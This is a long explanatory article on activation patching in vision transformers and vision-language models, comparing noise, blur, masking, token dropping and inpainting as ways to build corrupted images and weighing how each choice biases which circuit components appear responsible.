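# Causal interventions and corrupted images in the study of vision model circuits

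## How activation patching works and why images make it hard

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. A network turns its input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and researchers call the intermediate results activations. Activations are easy to read, but there are a great many of them, and researchers can't tell from an activation's value alone whether the output depends on it. So they intervene by changing an activation, letting the rest of the computation run, and observing the output.

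Activation patching, the usual form of the experiment, replaces some of a network's activations with those from a second run of the same network on a different input. The results depend heavily on that second input. For a language model, researchers can write a second sentence that differs from the first in one respect within seconds. There is no equally quick way to do this with photographs, so researchers have made do with noise, blur, painted-over objects and swapped objects. The choice affects which parts of a network appear responsible for a behaviour, and therefore any conclusion about whether an image classifier contains machinery for telling objects apart from their surroundings.

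### The vision transformer

These networks are mostly vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which applies a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to pictures with as few changes as possible. The model first cuts the picture into square tiles called image patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches when each is 16 pixels wide. The model flattens each patch's pixel values into a list, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector (768 numbers long in the base-sized model), and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a token, the unit that all later steps operate on. One extra token, the class token, corresponds to no part of the picture. At the end, a classifier uses only the class token to produce a score, or logit, for each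 class.

In between lie the layers, twelve in the base model, and each has an attention block and an MLP block. Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working side by side (again twelve), and each head computes, for every token, how much weight to give to every other token, then writes a weighted mix of what it read. The MLP, a small two-layer network, works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to a running sum, one vector per token, which researchers call the residual stream:

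residual stream after a layer = residual stream before it + outputs of the layer's heads + output of its MLP

Each block receives the sum of everything that earlier blocks wrote to the residual stream, so an experimenter can replace one term and leave the others alone. A component is an attention head or an MLP block, and an edge is the connection through the residual stream that carries one component's output to a later component. A circuit is a subset of components or edges that researchers claim carries out a specified behaviour. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, define their circuits by edges, which lets them cut a head's influence on one later component while keeping its influence on the rest.

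Unlike in a typical language model, where a token can receive information only from earlier tokens, every token in a vision transformer can receive information from every other token, starting in the first layer. Joseph (2024) points out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that this can make it unclear which way information is flowing.

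### Three runs, two directions

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three passes through the model. For example, the clean image could be a photograph of a zebra on grass, and the corrupted image a version without the zebra. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in the clean image and stores the activations. In the corrupted run, the experimenter feeds in the corrupted image and records the output. In the patched run, the experimenter feeds in the corrupted image again but overwrites a chosen component's activation with the one stored from the clean run, so all later layers work with the altered value. If the zebra score rises, the stored activation carried information the model needed to answer "zebra".

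The experimenter repeats the third run for every component of interest. A base-sized vision transformer has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so a full sweep takes 156 patched runs per pair of images. Sweeps can also be coarser or finer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) lists whole layers, attention heads and individual neurons as common units.

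Besides restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run, the experimenter can insert a corrupted activation in the clean run and see whether this disrupts the answer. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the first method denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising shows which are necessary for it.

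Their illustration uses three components, A, B and C, of which only C feeds the output. Suppose C gives the right answer only when A and B both send the right signal. In the corrupted run both signals are wrong, so restoring A or B alone doesn't bring the answer back. A researcher who only restores components will find C and miss the other two, while inserting a corrupted A into the clean run breaks the answer. Now suppose C needs the right signal from only one of A and B. Restoring either one brings the answer back, but inserting a corrupted version of either one alone has no effect, because the other still sends the right signal. A researcher who only inserts corrupted components would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

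Real transformers contain arrangements like the second one, except that the backup may be idle until another part fails. The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, where certain "name mover" heads copy a name from the sentence to the output. When researchers disable those heads, other heads start copying the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup head's direct contribution to the right name's lead over the wrong one rose from 0.07 in the intact network to 0.21 with the primary heads disabled. The contribution of a randomly chosen comparison head stayed near zero.

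Backups rarely make up the whole loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation for many heads in the later layers of the models it examined, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study that found about 70% compensation. At that rate, a head that adds 2 points to the right answer would appear to add only 0.6 when an experimenter disables it. These measurements all come from language models, so the 70% figure should not be assumed to hold for images. The reasoning still applies to any network with parallel routes, and it is a good argument for patching in both directions.

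A strong result from restoring a late activation doesn't show where the decisive computation took place, because that activation already includes the results of the computation upstream. For example, restoring the class token after the last layer brings back the zebra answer in full, because the classifier uses only that token.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) patched in both directions on a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to count black shapes on an otherwise empty picture. The clean image held two shapes and the corrupted image one. Patching the missing shape's token into the corrupted run raised the count from 1 to 2, and patching the corresponding empty token into the clean run lowered it from 2 to 1, both only in the early layers. Patching the class token also worked in both directions, but only in the last layers. The two directions agree,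 which is some reassurance that no hidden backup distorted either result, though the task is very simple.

### Logit difference and recovery

Ranking 156 components requires a more precise measure than "the score climbs". Most studies use the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the correct answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer, such as "zebra" minus "horse". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, so a head that responds to hooves and raises "zebra" and "horse" by the same amount will not show up. That is appropriate if the goal is to learn how the model tells the two animals apart.

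Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the correct answer because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a nearly linear function of that stream. Each component therefore contributes a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. Probability is not linear, so the same contribution of 2 logits may raise it by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. Zhang and Nanda add that probability can hide components that work against the correct answer. If the corruption has already pushed the probability close to zero, a harmful component can barely lower it further.

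Images differ in how sure the model is of them, so researchers put the result on a common scale, the recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

All three terms are logit differences. If the clean image gives 4, the corrupted image gives −2, and restoring one head in the corrupted run gives 1, then the head has closed 3 of the 6 points between corrupted and clean, and the recovery is 3/6 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the full clean result. For patching in the opposite direction, one can measure the drop from the clean result. An inserted activation that lowers it from 4 to 1 has removed half of the gap.

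The fraction can fall below 0 or above 1. If a patch takes the example from −2 to −3, the recovery is about −0.17, and the component pushed the model away from the correct answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which applies the same fraction to models that read bar charts, does not clip such values. A small denominator causes more trouble. If the corrupted image hardly confuses the model, so that the clean value is 4 and the corrupted value is 3.5, a meaningless change of 0.25 counts as a recovery of one half.

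A patch that damages the computation can also appear to restore it. If a patch does so much damage that every class gets the same logit, the logit difference is 0. In the example above, that counts as a recovery of (0 + 2)/6, or one third, even though the patch carried no information about zebras. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this problem and advise looking at the two logits separately. If the patch restored zebra information, the zebra logit should rise. If only the horse logit has fallen, the apparent recovery may be due to damage.

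Another complication is that the researcher has to choose which wrong answer to use. If the corrupted input shows a different thing, that thing is the obvious choice, but a noisy picture, or one with the object missing, has no natural wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda had this problem with noisy text and used the wrong answer from the matching swapped sentence, but many image experiments have no matching swap.

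### A minimal pair in text

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the property under study. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, works through the one that much of the field has practised on:

| Run | Input | Expected next word |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to | Mary |
| Corrupted | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to | John |

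The two sentences differ only in one name. Both are ordinary English of the same length, mention the same two people, and need a name at the end. Much of the model's computation handles these shared features and is the same in both runs, so swapping activations between the runs doesn't disturb it. The swap affects only the computation that tracks who is giving to whom. Taking the Mary logit minus the John logit also cancels anything that favours names in general, since that raises both logits. The model also has a constant bias towards "John", of about one logit according to Nanda. Repeating the experiment with the clean and corrupted sentences exchanged, then averaging the results, removes this bias.

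In Nanda's sweep over GPT-2 small, only the token of the swapped name matters in the early layers. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moves directly to the last token of the sentence, not through the words between. In this type of language model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. All the tokens before the swapped name therefore have identical activations in the two runs at every layer, and the experimenter can rule them out without running anything.

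The choice of input pair also determines what a patching experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that respond to the language, and may miss those that process the landmark. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words, which they call symmetric token replacement, over adding random noise to the words' vectors. Ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or an average, needs no second input, but researchers lose this control over what varies.

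### Why photographs have no equivalent

To build the text pair, a researcher can swap "John" for "Mary" because both are entries in the language model's fixed vocabulary of some fifty thousand tokens. An image patch holds hundreds of pixel values, each of which can change a little or a lot, and there is no list of meaningful combinations from which to choose a replacement. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The thousand classes of ImageNet, the photo collection on which many classifiers train, serve as a makeshift vocabulary, but they label whole pictures and leave most of their contents unnamed.

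Objects are also large. The zebra may cover sixty image patches, some of them only in part, so there is no single token to exchange. Żukowska and colleagues start from the observation that the evidence for a class is spread over many positions, so no corruption can be confined to one of them. Patching also has to cover many positions. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* has to patch all the visual tokens in a selected region of the chart, whereas changing the question put to the model involves only the few words that changed. Huang and Chang avoided the problem by aligning every shape with the grid, so that each image patch was either entirely black or entirely empty, but a zebra in a photograph does not align with the grid in this way.

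Replacing an object in an image also brings unintended changes. Replacing a zebra with a horse removes the stripes, but it also changes the outline, the colour, the shadow on the grass and the strip of background visible between the legs. Even very simple pictures have this problem. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, and that one can rarely match all such properties across two images, whereas text abstracts them away. Its workaround is to collect many 2s and many 3s and match them one to one so that the total distance between their internal representations is as small as possible. This assumes that distance in the representation reflects similarity in everything other than the digit. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, pair photographs by their labels,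 such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, and accept that the backgrounds differ.

A few questions do allow something close to a minimal pair. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors photographs left to right to study models that answer questions about pictures in words. Mirroring keeps every colour and texture, and the task stays equally hard. It works only where the answer is "left" or "right", because mirroring a photograph of a zebra doesn't change which animal it shows.

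The last obstacle is inside the network, so a perfect image editor would not remove it. Even if only the zebra's pixels changed, the tokens of the grass and the sky would also differ between the two runs after the first attention block, because attention passes them information from the zebra's tokens. The text pair had a stretch of tokens that could not differ, but the image pair has none. In Huang and Chang's counting experiment, one shape appeared in both images, in the same place and with the same black pixels. Copying its middle-layer token from the two-shape run into the one-shape run raised the count from 1 to 2, and copying in the other direction lowered the count. The unaltered shape's token therefore carried some information about the rest of the scene. That information was rough, since with three shapes in the clean image, restoring the token of the shared shape raised the count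 from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

Background tokens can hold information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) examined tokens with unusually large activations and found that a single one identified the picture far better than an ordinary token did. Its explanation is that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant image patches and use their tokens to store information about the whole image, losing local detail in the process. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), these tokens appear in uninformative areas such as uniform background. A patch of plain sky may thus hold a summary of the scene, including the zebra. In such a model, restoring only the background tokens may also restore information about the zebra, and restoring only the zebra's tokens may leave some of that information out. Image information can also reach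 the text tokens. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) keeps the text prompt fixed while changing the image, and notes that the model's states at the prompt's words can still differ because those words attend to different images.

### What a corrupted image has to do

A corrupted image has to be designed to meet three conditions that the text pair met without effort. It should remove the target information, or there is nothing to restore. It should leave everything else unchanged, or the sweep will pick out components that process the accidental differences. And it should stay in distribution, meaning that it resembles the model's training data, because a model may stop working in its usual way on unfamiliar input. A restored activation can then score well because it repairs a broken computation, whether or not it has anything to do with zebras. Żukowska and colleagues ask for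 roughly this combination, and Golovanevsky and colleagues stress the first and third conditions.

No rule for making corrupted images, or corruption baseline, meets all three demands for an ordinary photograph, because the demands conflict. Removing the zebra completely means also removing traces of it beyond its own pixels. If one fills the animal's exact outline with grey, the grey area is still shaped like a zebra. A large rectangle hides the shape but also covers much of the grass. The savannah itself is evidence, since a classifier may well have learned that zebras stand in dry grass. Under a strict reading of the first demand, the scenery would have to be removed too, which would leave hardly anything unchanged.

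Keeping the corrupted image natural causes other problems. The smallest change, blanking out the zebra, leaves a hole that would not appear in a real photograph. Filling the hole with realistic grass adds content that was not in the clean image, and the model will respond to that content too. The most natural substitute is another animal in the same spot, such as a horse, but horses and zebras both have manes, four legs and a similar build. Patching will show no effect for the components that process these shared features, even if the model relies heavily on them.

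Which requirement to relax therefore depends on the question. The horse is an excellent corrupted image for finding the components that distinguish zebras from horses, but it is nearly useless for finding those that group image patches into objects, because most of the patches that belonged together in the clean image still do.

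## Corrupting the image with noise, blur or a mask

The easiest way to make a corrupted image is to damage the clean one. Adding random noise, a blur or a grey rectangle takes a line or two of code, works on any photograph and needs no second picture. But noise, blur and masks remove different information from the image, and they also add features that few photographs contain. Both effects influence which components a patching sweep will pick out.

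### Where the noise goes, and how much of it

The practice of corrupting inputs with noise comes from research on language models. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adopted it from Meng and colleagues, who added noise to the words naming a sentence's subject and then restored clean activations one at a time. Their experiment was fairly narrow because it left the rest of the sentence intact. Work on images has tended to add noise to the whole image.

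Both main noise studies examine vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about a picture. An image encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the picture into a list of vectors called image embeddings. Usually after a conversion step, a language model takes in these vectors as visual tokens alongside the words of the question. An experimenter can therefore add noise to the pixels, the image embeddings or the visual tokens.

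Pixel noise does the least damage of these methods for a given strength. Each number in an image patch's first vector is a weighted sum of 768 pixel values (16 by 16 pixels in three colours), and independent noise largely cancels in such sums. For example, the average of 256 pixels in one colour has a sixteenth of the noise of a single pixel. Moderate pixel noise therefore ruins fine texture but leaves large light and dark areas readable. Noise added after the sums isn't averaged in this way, so it damages coarse and fine information alike.

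Where the noise enters also determines which components the experiment can test. If it enters after the image encoder, every activation inside the encoder is identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so patching one of them changes nothing. Both noise studies below add their noise at that point, so they can show something about how a language model uses visual information, but not how the encoder computed it. Researchers looking for a circuit in an image classifier have to add the noise to the pixels or the first patch vectors.

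One can set the strength as a multiple k of the standard deviation σ of the clean values. If the noise is independent of those values, the correlation between a clean value and its noisy version is

correlation = 1 / √(1 + k²)

At k = 1 this is 0.71, and at k = 3 it is 0.32. The spread of the values also grows by a factor of √(1 + k²), so at k = 3 the corrupted values spread about 3.2 times as widely as the clean ones. Stronger noise removes more information but also takes the model further out of distribution, and no value of k separates the two effects.

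### Multiplicative noise in BLIP

Palit and colleagues worked on BLIP, a vision-language model with an image encoder, a question encoder that combines the question's words with the image embeddings, and an answer decoder. They used questions about colour because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly, against 26% of questions about location and 3% of counting questions. (BLIP tended to write digits where the dataset expected words, which explains much of the last figure.)

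For each image, the experimenters multiplied all 577 embeddings by one noise sample ε, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation ν, although the paper describes this as adding noise. If ε is a single number, as the wording suggests, all the embeddings grow or shrink by the same factor, and they change sign whenever ε is negative, which happens in about 42% of draws at ν = 5. The relations between the embeddings would then not change. BLIP would fail because the values lie far outside their usual range, even though much of the information about the picture would still be there.

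To choose ν, Palit and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs for each. They scored every restored activation with the recovery fraction, using the probability of the correct answer in place of the logit difference. Nearly every patch "restored" the answer when the noise was very weak, because the noise had done little damage, and hardly any did when it was very strong. They chose ν = 5. Average recovery was negative at a few noise levels, and performance did not fall steadily as ν rose, which they list among the results they could not explain.

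At that setting, only the last of the question encoder's twelve layers and the last three layers of the answer decoder mattered much. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process vision and language separately until the end, or that the final layers may override weaker contributions from earlier ones. But the experiment would probably have favoured late layers however BLIP processes images, because the question encoder takes in the image embeddings again at each layer. A clean state restored at layer 5 therefore mixes with corrupted embeddings at layers 6 to 11. A state restored at the last layer has no later encoder layers in which to mix with them, and it already includes the results of all the earlier layers.

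### Noise on every visual token

In a more recent study, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set the noise by a rule that carries over from model to model. They investigated why vision-language models report objects that are not in the picture, and tested five models from four families: Qwen3-VL, LLaVA, Llama-3.2-Vision and two sizes of InternVL3. They asked the models whether a certain object was present, using an adversarial set of questions about absent objects that often accompany the visible ones, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate.

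The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise to all visual tokens at the language model's input. Its standard deviation is three times that of the clean visual tokens, computed afresh for each image. The patched run then restores one component, here a whole attention block or an MLP block (not a single head). With Δ for the logit difference, the two quantities are

indirect effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

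total effect = Δ(clean) − Δ(corrupted)

The indirect effect divided by the total effect is the recovery.

Liu and colleagues justify the strength of the noise by the drop in accuracy to about 50% in the corrupted run, which is chance for a yes-or-no question. This shows that the model no longer answers from the picture, but not whether the information has gone or the model has stopped working. A model that answers "no" to every question also scores 50% when half of the correct answers are "no". This happened elsewhere in the same study when the experimenters switched off one group of components completely. Four of the five models then scored exactly 50%, with no invented objects.

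To find the components behind hallucination, they ran the sweep on 1,000 questions per model and compared the normalised indirect effects on correctly answered questions with those on hallucinated ones. They kept components for which the two groups differed by more than 0.3 standard deviations and the difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which left between 26 and 48 per model. They call the components with a larger effect on correct answers the visual grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect on wrong answers the hallucination pathway. Grounding components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and hallucination components in the early layers and near both ends of the network. All five models shared this broad arrangement, but their layer-by-layer profiles had little in common, even for the two sizes of InternVL3.

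Restoring a whole pathway at once had, on average, 0.32 times the summed effect of restoring its components individually. The components therefore carry much the same information, and a sweep that restores them one by one counts it several times.

Liu and colleagues give most weight to a change of sign in the average indirect effect of the grounding components, which was positive on correctly answered questions and negative on hallucinated ones in every model. They conclude that on hallucinated questions these components have come to encode the model's non-visual guess. However, part of the reversal follows from the definitions. On a hallucinated question the clean run gives the wrong answer, so any component that moves the corrupted run towards the clean one will lower Δ. The component may have the same function in both cases. The definitions can't explain the whole result, since the hallucination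 pathway shows no consistent reversal, but they make the finding weaker than it appears.

Their suppression test is more convincing, partly because it doesn't involve noise. They scaled down the output of the hallucination components on intact images, choosing the settings on 100 questions and measuring the result on 400 others. Hallucinations fell by 40% (LLaVA) to 76% (Llama-3.2-Vision), and accuracy dropped by no more than two percentage points. As a control, they applied the same scaling to the same number of randomly chosen components in three of the models, and hallucinations rose slightly. Some of the counts are small. LLaVA's hallucination rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0%, which means six wrong answers instead of ten on about 200 questions about absent objects. The LLaVA result also covers only the ten strongest hallucination components, because scaling all 30 lowered accuracy by nine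 points.

### What noise on the whole image tests

Adding noise to every visual token removes the zebra, along with the grass, the light, the layout and the information that the picture was taken outdoors. A component scores well if it carries any of this information and the answer depends on it. Suppose the correct answer to "Is there a fork in the picture?" is "no". Restoring a component could raise Δ because it carries the result of looking for a fork-shaped object, or the information that the scene is a car park. Subtracting one logit from the other limits the result to information that affects the answer, but it doesn't separate one visual property from another, so the sweep finds routes by which visual information in general reaches the output.

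Adding noise to the image is a reasonable way to test whether a model uses the picture or ignores it and guesses from the question, which is roughly what happens in hallucination. It is much less useful for studying one visual operation, such as grouping image patches into objects, because the noise disables every other operation too. A component that only passes on colour will look as important as one that marks where an object ends.

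Converting an image to greyscale is a more selective corruption, because it removes colour but leaves outlines and textures in place. *Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, a student project, used small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, as clean images and greyscale versions of the same photographs as corrupted images. The fine-tuned vision transformer often misclassified the greyscale versions, for instance labelling a deer as a cat. Across 1,000 images, restoring three consecutive attention layers at a time raised the probability of the correct class most around the fourth of the twelve layers and near the last. Restoring single layers had no distinctive effect. Some of the restored performance may reflect the model's unfamiliarity with grey pictures rather than its use of colour as evidence.

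### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a Gaussian bell curve, and the operation is a convolution, meaning that the same weights slide across the whole image:

blurred(u) = Σ g(u − v) · image(v), summed over all pixels v

g(d) = exp(−|d|² / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

Here σ is the width of the blur in pixels. The weights add up to 1, so the average colour of a large area hardly changes. Detail disappears according to its size. A pattern of stripes that repeats every p pixels keeps a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/p²) of its contrast, which for σ = 10 gives:

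| Stripes repeat every | Contrast left |
|---|---|
| 10 pixels | practically none |
| 20 pixels | 0.7% |
| 50 pixels | 45% |
| 100 pixels | 82% |
| 200 pixels | 95% |

Blurring an image removes texture and fine edges but keeps colour, layout and coarse shape. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, for example, a strong enough blur removes a zebra's stripes and the sharp line of its back, leaving a greyish shape of about the right size and proportions, in the right place, on a yellowish background.

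Patching overlooks components that process what the original and corrupted images share. A blurred image keeps the original's average colour and the position and rough outlines of its large objects, so a sweep with blurred images will miss components that process these features and favour those that process stripes, fur and sharp contours.

The gap is a problem for studying how a classifier separates objects from their surroundings. Blurring would reveal a component that finds boundaries from a change of texture, but it could miss one that groups neighbouring image patches because they share a colour or form a dark region on a light one, even if that component did most of the separating. A negative result with a blurred image as the corrupted input is therefore not evidence against a segmentation circuit. Blurring does suit questions about edge detection, and the student project on greyscale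 images lists it as a possible next step for studying them.

Nearly everything researchers have measured about blur and masks comes from input attribution, the study of which pixels a model's answer depends on. These experiments alter pixels and observe the output, so the results below measure the importance of pixels, not of attention heads or MLP blocks. They are relevant to circuits only because a patching experiment also starts by running the model on an altered image.

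Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, compared blur (σ = 10), constant colour and random noise as ways to delete part of an image. Their method searches for the smallest region whose deletion makes a classifier's score for the right class collapse. The search often lowered the score by adding patterns to the image. In one case it introduced sharp, unnatural marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the classifier had recognised, and in another it drew swirls along the rim of a cup. They found that noise and constant colour were more prone to this than blur because they create hard colour contrasts, so they made blur their standard choice. They also forced the masks to be smooth and randomly shifted them so that no mask could depend on exact pixel positions. Masks found with these precautions lowered the scores on 5,000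 ImageNet photographs under all three kinds of deletion, which suggests that the regions themselves mattered.

Blur is a mild way to corrupt an image, but it leaves behind some of the information it is meant to remove. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred entire ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell by eye what many of them showed. The stated width of their blur was σ = 10, but the filter covered only 21 by 21 pixels. This cut the Gaussian off one standard deviation from the centre and left an effective width of between five and six pixels. A full Gaussian with σ = 10 would have hidden more.

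Increasing σ helps only up to a point. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a very strongly blurred image looks like one constant colour. Such an image has the same faults as a constant fill.

### Constant fills and dropped tokens

A mask covers a chosen region with something that is supposed to carry no information. The simplest fill is black. The average colour of the training images is also common and is better justified, because image models usually subtract that average from their input, which turns the filled pixels into zeros. The activations inside the model are still not zero. A vision transformer, for example, adds a position vector and learned constants to the masked patch, and the resulting token takes part in attention like any other. The edge between the fill and the photograph is also a strong visual feature.

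A constant fill has a blind spot for its own colour. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, demonstrate this for integrated gradients, a method that scores each pixel by

importance of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient on the straight path from x′ to x

where x is the image, x′ is the fill, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes with the pixel. With a black fill, every black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets a score of zero, even if it belongs to a killer whale and the classifier depends on it. Activation patching inherits the difficulty. A black mask over a killer whale changes the white markings and leaves most of the animal as it was, so components that process the black parts may have little to restore.

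Noise fills have no fixed blind spot, and averaging over many random draws reduces the effect of pixels matching the noise by chance. Blur instead misses pixels that match their neighbours, because it leaves them unchanged. Sturmfels and colleagues compared these choices on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by deleting the pixels that each version ranked highest and measuring how fast the score fell. Uniform noise and real training images did best as x′ in most of these tests, but the blurred version did equally well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them. A test may therefore favour a method that uses the same fill, and Sturmfels and colleagues decline to name a best choice.

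Vision transformers let an experimenter remove an object from an image without choosing a fill colour or creating an artificial edge. A transformer processes a set of tokens and accepts a smaller set, so the experimenter can delete the tokens that overlap the object, after the model has added the position vectors, and pass on the rest. This does not work in a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a complete rectangle of pixels and therefore needs a value at every position.

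Dropping tokens is cleaner than painting over them, but it still changes how the model processes the rest of the image. Within a head, each token's attention weights sum to 1. If 60% of the class token's attention goes to the zebra and 40% to the background, removing the zebra's tokens shifts all of the attention to the background and multiplies each background token's weight by 2.5. The head's output therefore loses the zebra's contribution and gains a larger one from the background. The remaining position vectors also show where tokens are missing, so the gap could in principle reveal the zebra's outline.

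Deleting the object's tokens also limits activation patching, because the corrupted run then has no activations at those positions to overwrite with clean values. An experimenter can still restore the class token or the background tokens, but testing the object's own tokens requires a corrupted image in which those tokens exist.

### How far the choice of fill changes the answer

Jain and colleagues measured how masks affect a classifier's predictions. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels in random order, or starting with the most or the least important ones. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the squares black, and for a small vision transformer they dropped the corresponding tokens. With half of the squares removed, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". In a photograph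 of a flatworm, for example, the black squares resembled a crossword more strongly than the remaining pixels resembled the animal. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to its original ones. The vision transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class.

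That comparison changes both the type of network and the method of removal. Jain and colleagues separated the two in an appendix by also painting squares black for the vision transformer. With black squares, its bias was already much smaller than ResNet-50's, and dropping tokens reduced it further. The architecture therefore accounts for a good part of the difference, which is encouraging for circuit studies that mask images for vision transformers, since they often need a fill. Changing the fill helped ResNet-50 very little. The average colour, a random colour per image and a random colour per pixel all gave results close to black, while blur reduced the bias without removing it.

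The bias also affected explanations that depend on masks. LIME, a popular attribution method, switches regions of an image on and off a thousand times and fits a linear model to the results. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and checked, for each of the 28 pairs of colours, whether LIME ranked the same regions highest. For ResNet-50, the agreement was hardly better than between random rankings. They then blacked out regions of the image and found that ResNet-50's prediction changed about as fast with random regions as with LIME's top regions. Retraining the network on images with half of the squares missing fixed this, but it also produced a different network from the one under study.

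In another experiment, which comes closer to removing a whole object, they removed the people from 21,634 MS-COCO photographs and checked whether a model still listed the same other objects. The list stayed more consistent for the vision transformer with dropped tokens than for ResNet-50 with black boxes. In a patching experiment, a corruption that disturbs the other objects would give every component that processes them something to restore.

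*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) widened the comparison to eleven fills and more than fifteen attribution methods. It used the Deletion test, which replaces the pixels each method ranks highest with a fill and favors the method that makes the score drop fastest. The order of the methods changed substantially with the fill, on both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

They also show that the problem exists even in a simple linear model, whose output is the sum of each pixel value xᵢ times a weight wᵢ. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the pixel's value was. If one pixel has weight 3 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9, then zeroing them changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9, while adding noise changes it by 1.5 and 0.5 on average. The two methods rank the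 pixels in opposite order, even though both correctly measure how the model responds.

The same arithmetic applies to components. For small changes, the effect of restoring an activation is roughly

effect ≈ gradient × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

The corrupted image affects the score through the difference in brackets and through the gradient, which depends on the run used to measure it. Two corruptions that shift a head's activation by different amounts will give that head different scores, even though the head and its connections are the same. Rankings of components should therefore depend on the fill, as rankings of pixels do. Measuring the size of this effect requires a direct comparison that changes only the corruption and keeps the model and task the same.

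Picard and colleagues also looked for a fill that removes information and keeps the image in distribution. They measured removal by how far the model's logits fell, and unfamiliarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. No existing fill did well on both measures, because those that removed more information also made stranger images. In most cases, the model confidently predicted particular classes even for images that consisted only of fill. Generative infill didn't resolve the conflict either. They propose computing an image that brings the activations just before the classifier close to zero. This gave a better compromise than the other fills, but the image has to be computed separately for each model, and near-zero activations at the end don't guarantee a neutral state in the layers where a circuit might lie.

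Confident predictions on blank images suggest that the corruption itself can distort patching results. If masking a zebra makes the model predict "crossword puzzle", a component that responds to the mask's edges will score well when its clean activation is restored, because the evidence for "crossword puzzle" disappears and the probability of "zebra" rises. Measuring the zebra logit minus the horse logit avoids part of this problem because it excludes the crossword logit. Placing a mask of the same size over empty grass would reveal more of the problem, since components that react to the mask should score about as well there.

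The bias may be shallower than these results suggest. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reduces it with a linear correction of the logits, without changing the model, and therefore describes the bias as superficial. The paper notes that other classes of model may be harder to correct, and that it is not known how the bias varies with the architecture and the diversity of the data. If most of the distortion is a regular shift at the output, the activations inside a masked run could still be fairly normal, which would make patching more reliable. But a successful correction of the logits doesn't establish this, because very different internal states can produce logits that the same formula corrects.

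## Removing the object by inpainting

Inpainting replaces the zebra with scenery, whereas a mask or a blur leaves a grey shape or a smudge in its place. A generative model receives the photograph with a hole where the zebra was and fills it with plausible content, ideally the grass behind the animal. The result looks like an ordinary photograph of a savannah and matches the clean image at every pixel outside the hole.

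### Filling the hole with a generative model

The idea comes from input attribution. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, objected that grey or blurred regions make a classifier judge images unlike any in its training data. They asked instead how it would respond, on average, to whatever might plausibly have been in the hidden region:

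score without the region = average of p(class | visible part, fill), over fills drawn from p(fill | visible part)

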